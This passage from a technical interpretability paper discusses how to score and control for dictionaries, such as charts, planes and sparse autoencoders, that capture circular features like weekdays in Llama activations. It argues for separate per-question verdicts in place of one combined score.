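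Even so, the plane succeeds for some purposes. Fel and colleagues separate the problem of selecting which objects are present in an activation from the problem of finding where the activation lies on each. A plane that is active for every weekday, and for nothing else, solves the first problem, and its coordinates contain all the information needed for the second. Bhalla and colleagues would count this as capture, which is better than spreading the ring over many latents. Someone who wants to find or change the weekday in a model has good reason to prefer one plane to four arcs.

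When a single chart's subspace is large enough to contain the whole curve, there is nothing to join, so the joining scores should be recorded as "not tested" rather than as a pass or a fail. Otherwise, a method that always returns a large enough subspace would get full marks without joining any charts. A test of joining therefore needs rank-1 charts.

The set of seven single-day charts fails every joining score, but it may be the most accurate of the four sets, because there is evidence that Llama represents the weekdays as seven separate states. Weekdays can therefore illustrate the scores, but joining should be judged on a curve whose gaps are less disputed, such as the circles for modular addition.

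### Controls

A score means little unless we know what a poor dictionary would get. The following controls cover the main ways a dictionary could score well by accident.

| Control | Procedure | Result that would cast doubt on a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Recompute the order and angle scores with the known values in random order | Many shuffled orders score as well as the true one |
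| Random charts | Use the same number of charts with the same rank, with centres at random activations and random directions | The random charts also join into a ring |
| Matched covariance, no ring | Fit the dictionary to points with the same mean and covariance but no circular shape | The dictionary still returns a ring |
| Held-out values | Leave some values out of training, then locate them with the finished charts | They land outside the gap between their neighbours |
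| Several seeds | Repeat the training from different random starting points | The order or the number of active charts changes |
| Equal-capacity SAE | Train a sparse autoencoder with as many learned vectors and score it in the same way | It scores as well as the charts |

A tester who shuffles the labels can try all 360 circular orderings of the seven days of the week. Longer curves require sampling the orderings, as Kumar and colleagues did in their probe test. They also compared their interventions with random subspaces of equal rank.

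The most important control for a plane is a set of points with the same covariance. An evenly filled circle has the same covariance as a round Gaussian cloud, so one plane explains both perfectly. For the seven averages, we can make this control by multiplying the table of averages by a random orthogonal matrix that leaves the overall mean unchanged. This gives seven new points in the same plane with the same covariance, but usually not on a circle.

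Holding out some sentences about Thursday tests whether the dictionary generalizes to other wording, while holding out all of them tests whether its charts continue across the gap between Wednesday and Friday. On a ring of seven days, this gap is 103 degrees wide, so failing to bridge it is not necessarily an error. Numbers are more suitable for this second test because leaving out all those that end in 3 creates only small gaps.

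Training with different seeds can reveal inactive charts. When Coomans and colleagues tried to fit the chart autoencoder of Schonscheck and colleagues to images, one or two charts covered the entire data set and the others stayed inactive. A tester should report the number of active charts for each run. Kumar and colleagues applied a stricter standard, requiring their strongest results to hold for all nine combinations of three seeds and three settings of the prior.

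An autoencoder can match charts on coverage and order. Four rank-1 charts have four centres and four directions, so a fair comparison gives the autoencoder eight decoder directions. Eight evenly spaced directions, two active at a time, can rebuild a circle exactly. Neighbouring directions are active together, so their links form a ring in the correct order. Charts could still be better at rejecting decoys or giving a usable local coordinate, but the tester would have to demonstrate it.

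### A profile of scores

Combining the scores into one number would make dictionaries easy to rank, but it can hide how they fail. In the seven-day example, suppose each numerical score has a value between 0 and 1, accepting the ring's centre counts as 0, a single loop counts as 1, and scores that don't apply are left out. The average of variance explained, coverage, silence, loop shape, links, angle and distance is then 0.77 for the wrongly joined arcs. Only five of these scores apply to the plane, and their average is 0.80. The two averages are almost equal, even though the arcs are in the wrong order and the plane has no joins at all.

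Dictionaries should instead get a separate verdict on each question, as Kumar and colleagues propose for probes, with "not tested" as a possible entry.

A tester can also check the scores in sequence, from coverage to chart order to correlation of distances, then stop at the first clear failure and report where it occurred. The order of the charts is irrelevant if the dictionary doesn't cover the curve, and a high correlation of distances is probably an accident if the order is wrong. Somebody who needs to rank dictionaries can still choose the one score that matters for the task, such as silence for detecting weekdays or output energy for steering, and state that choice before fitting any dictionary.
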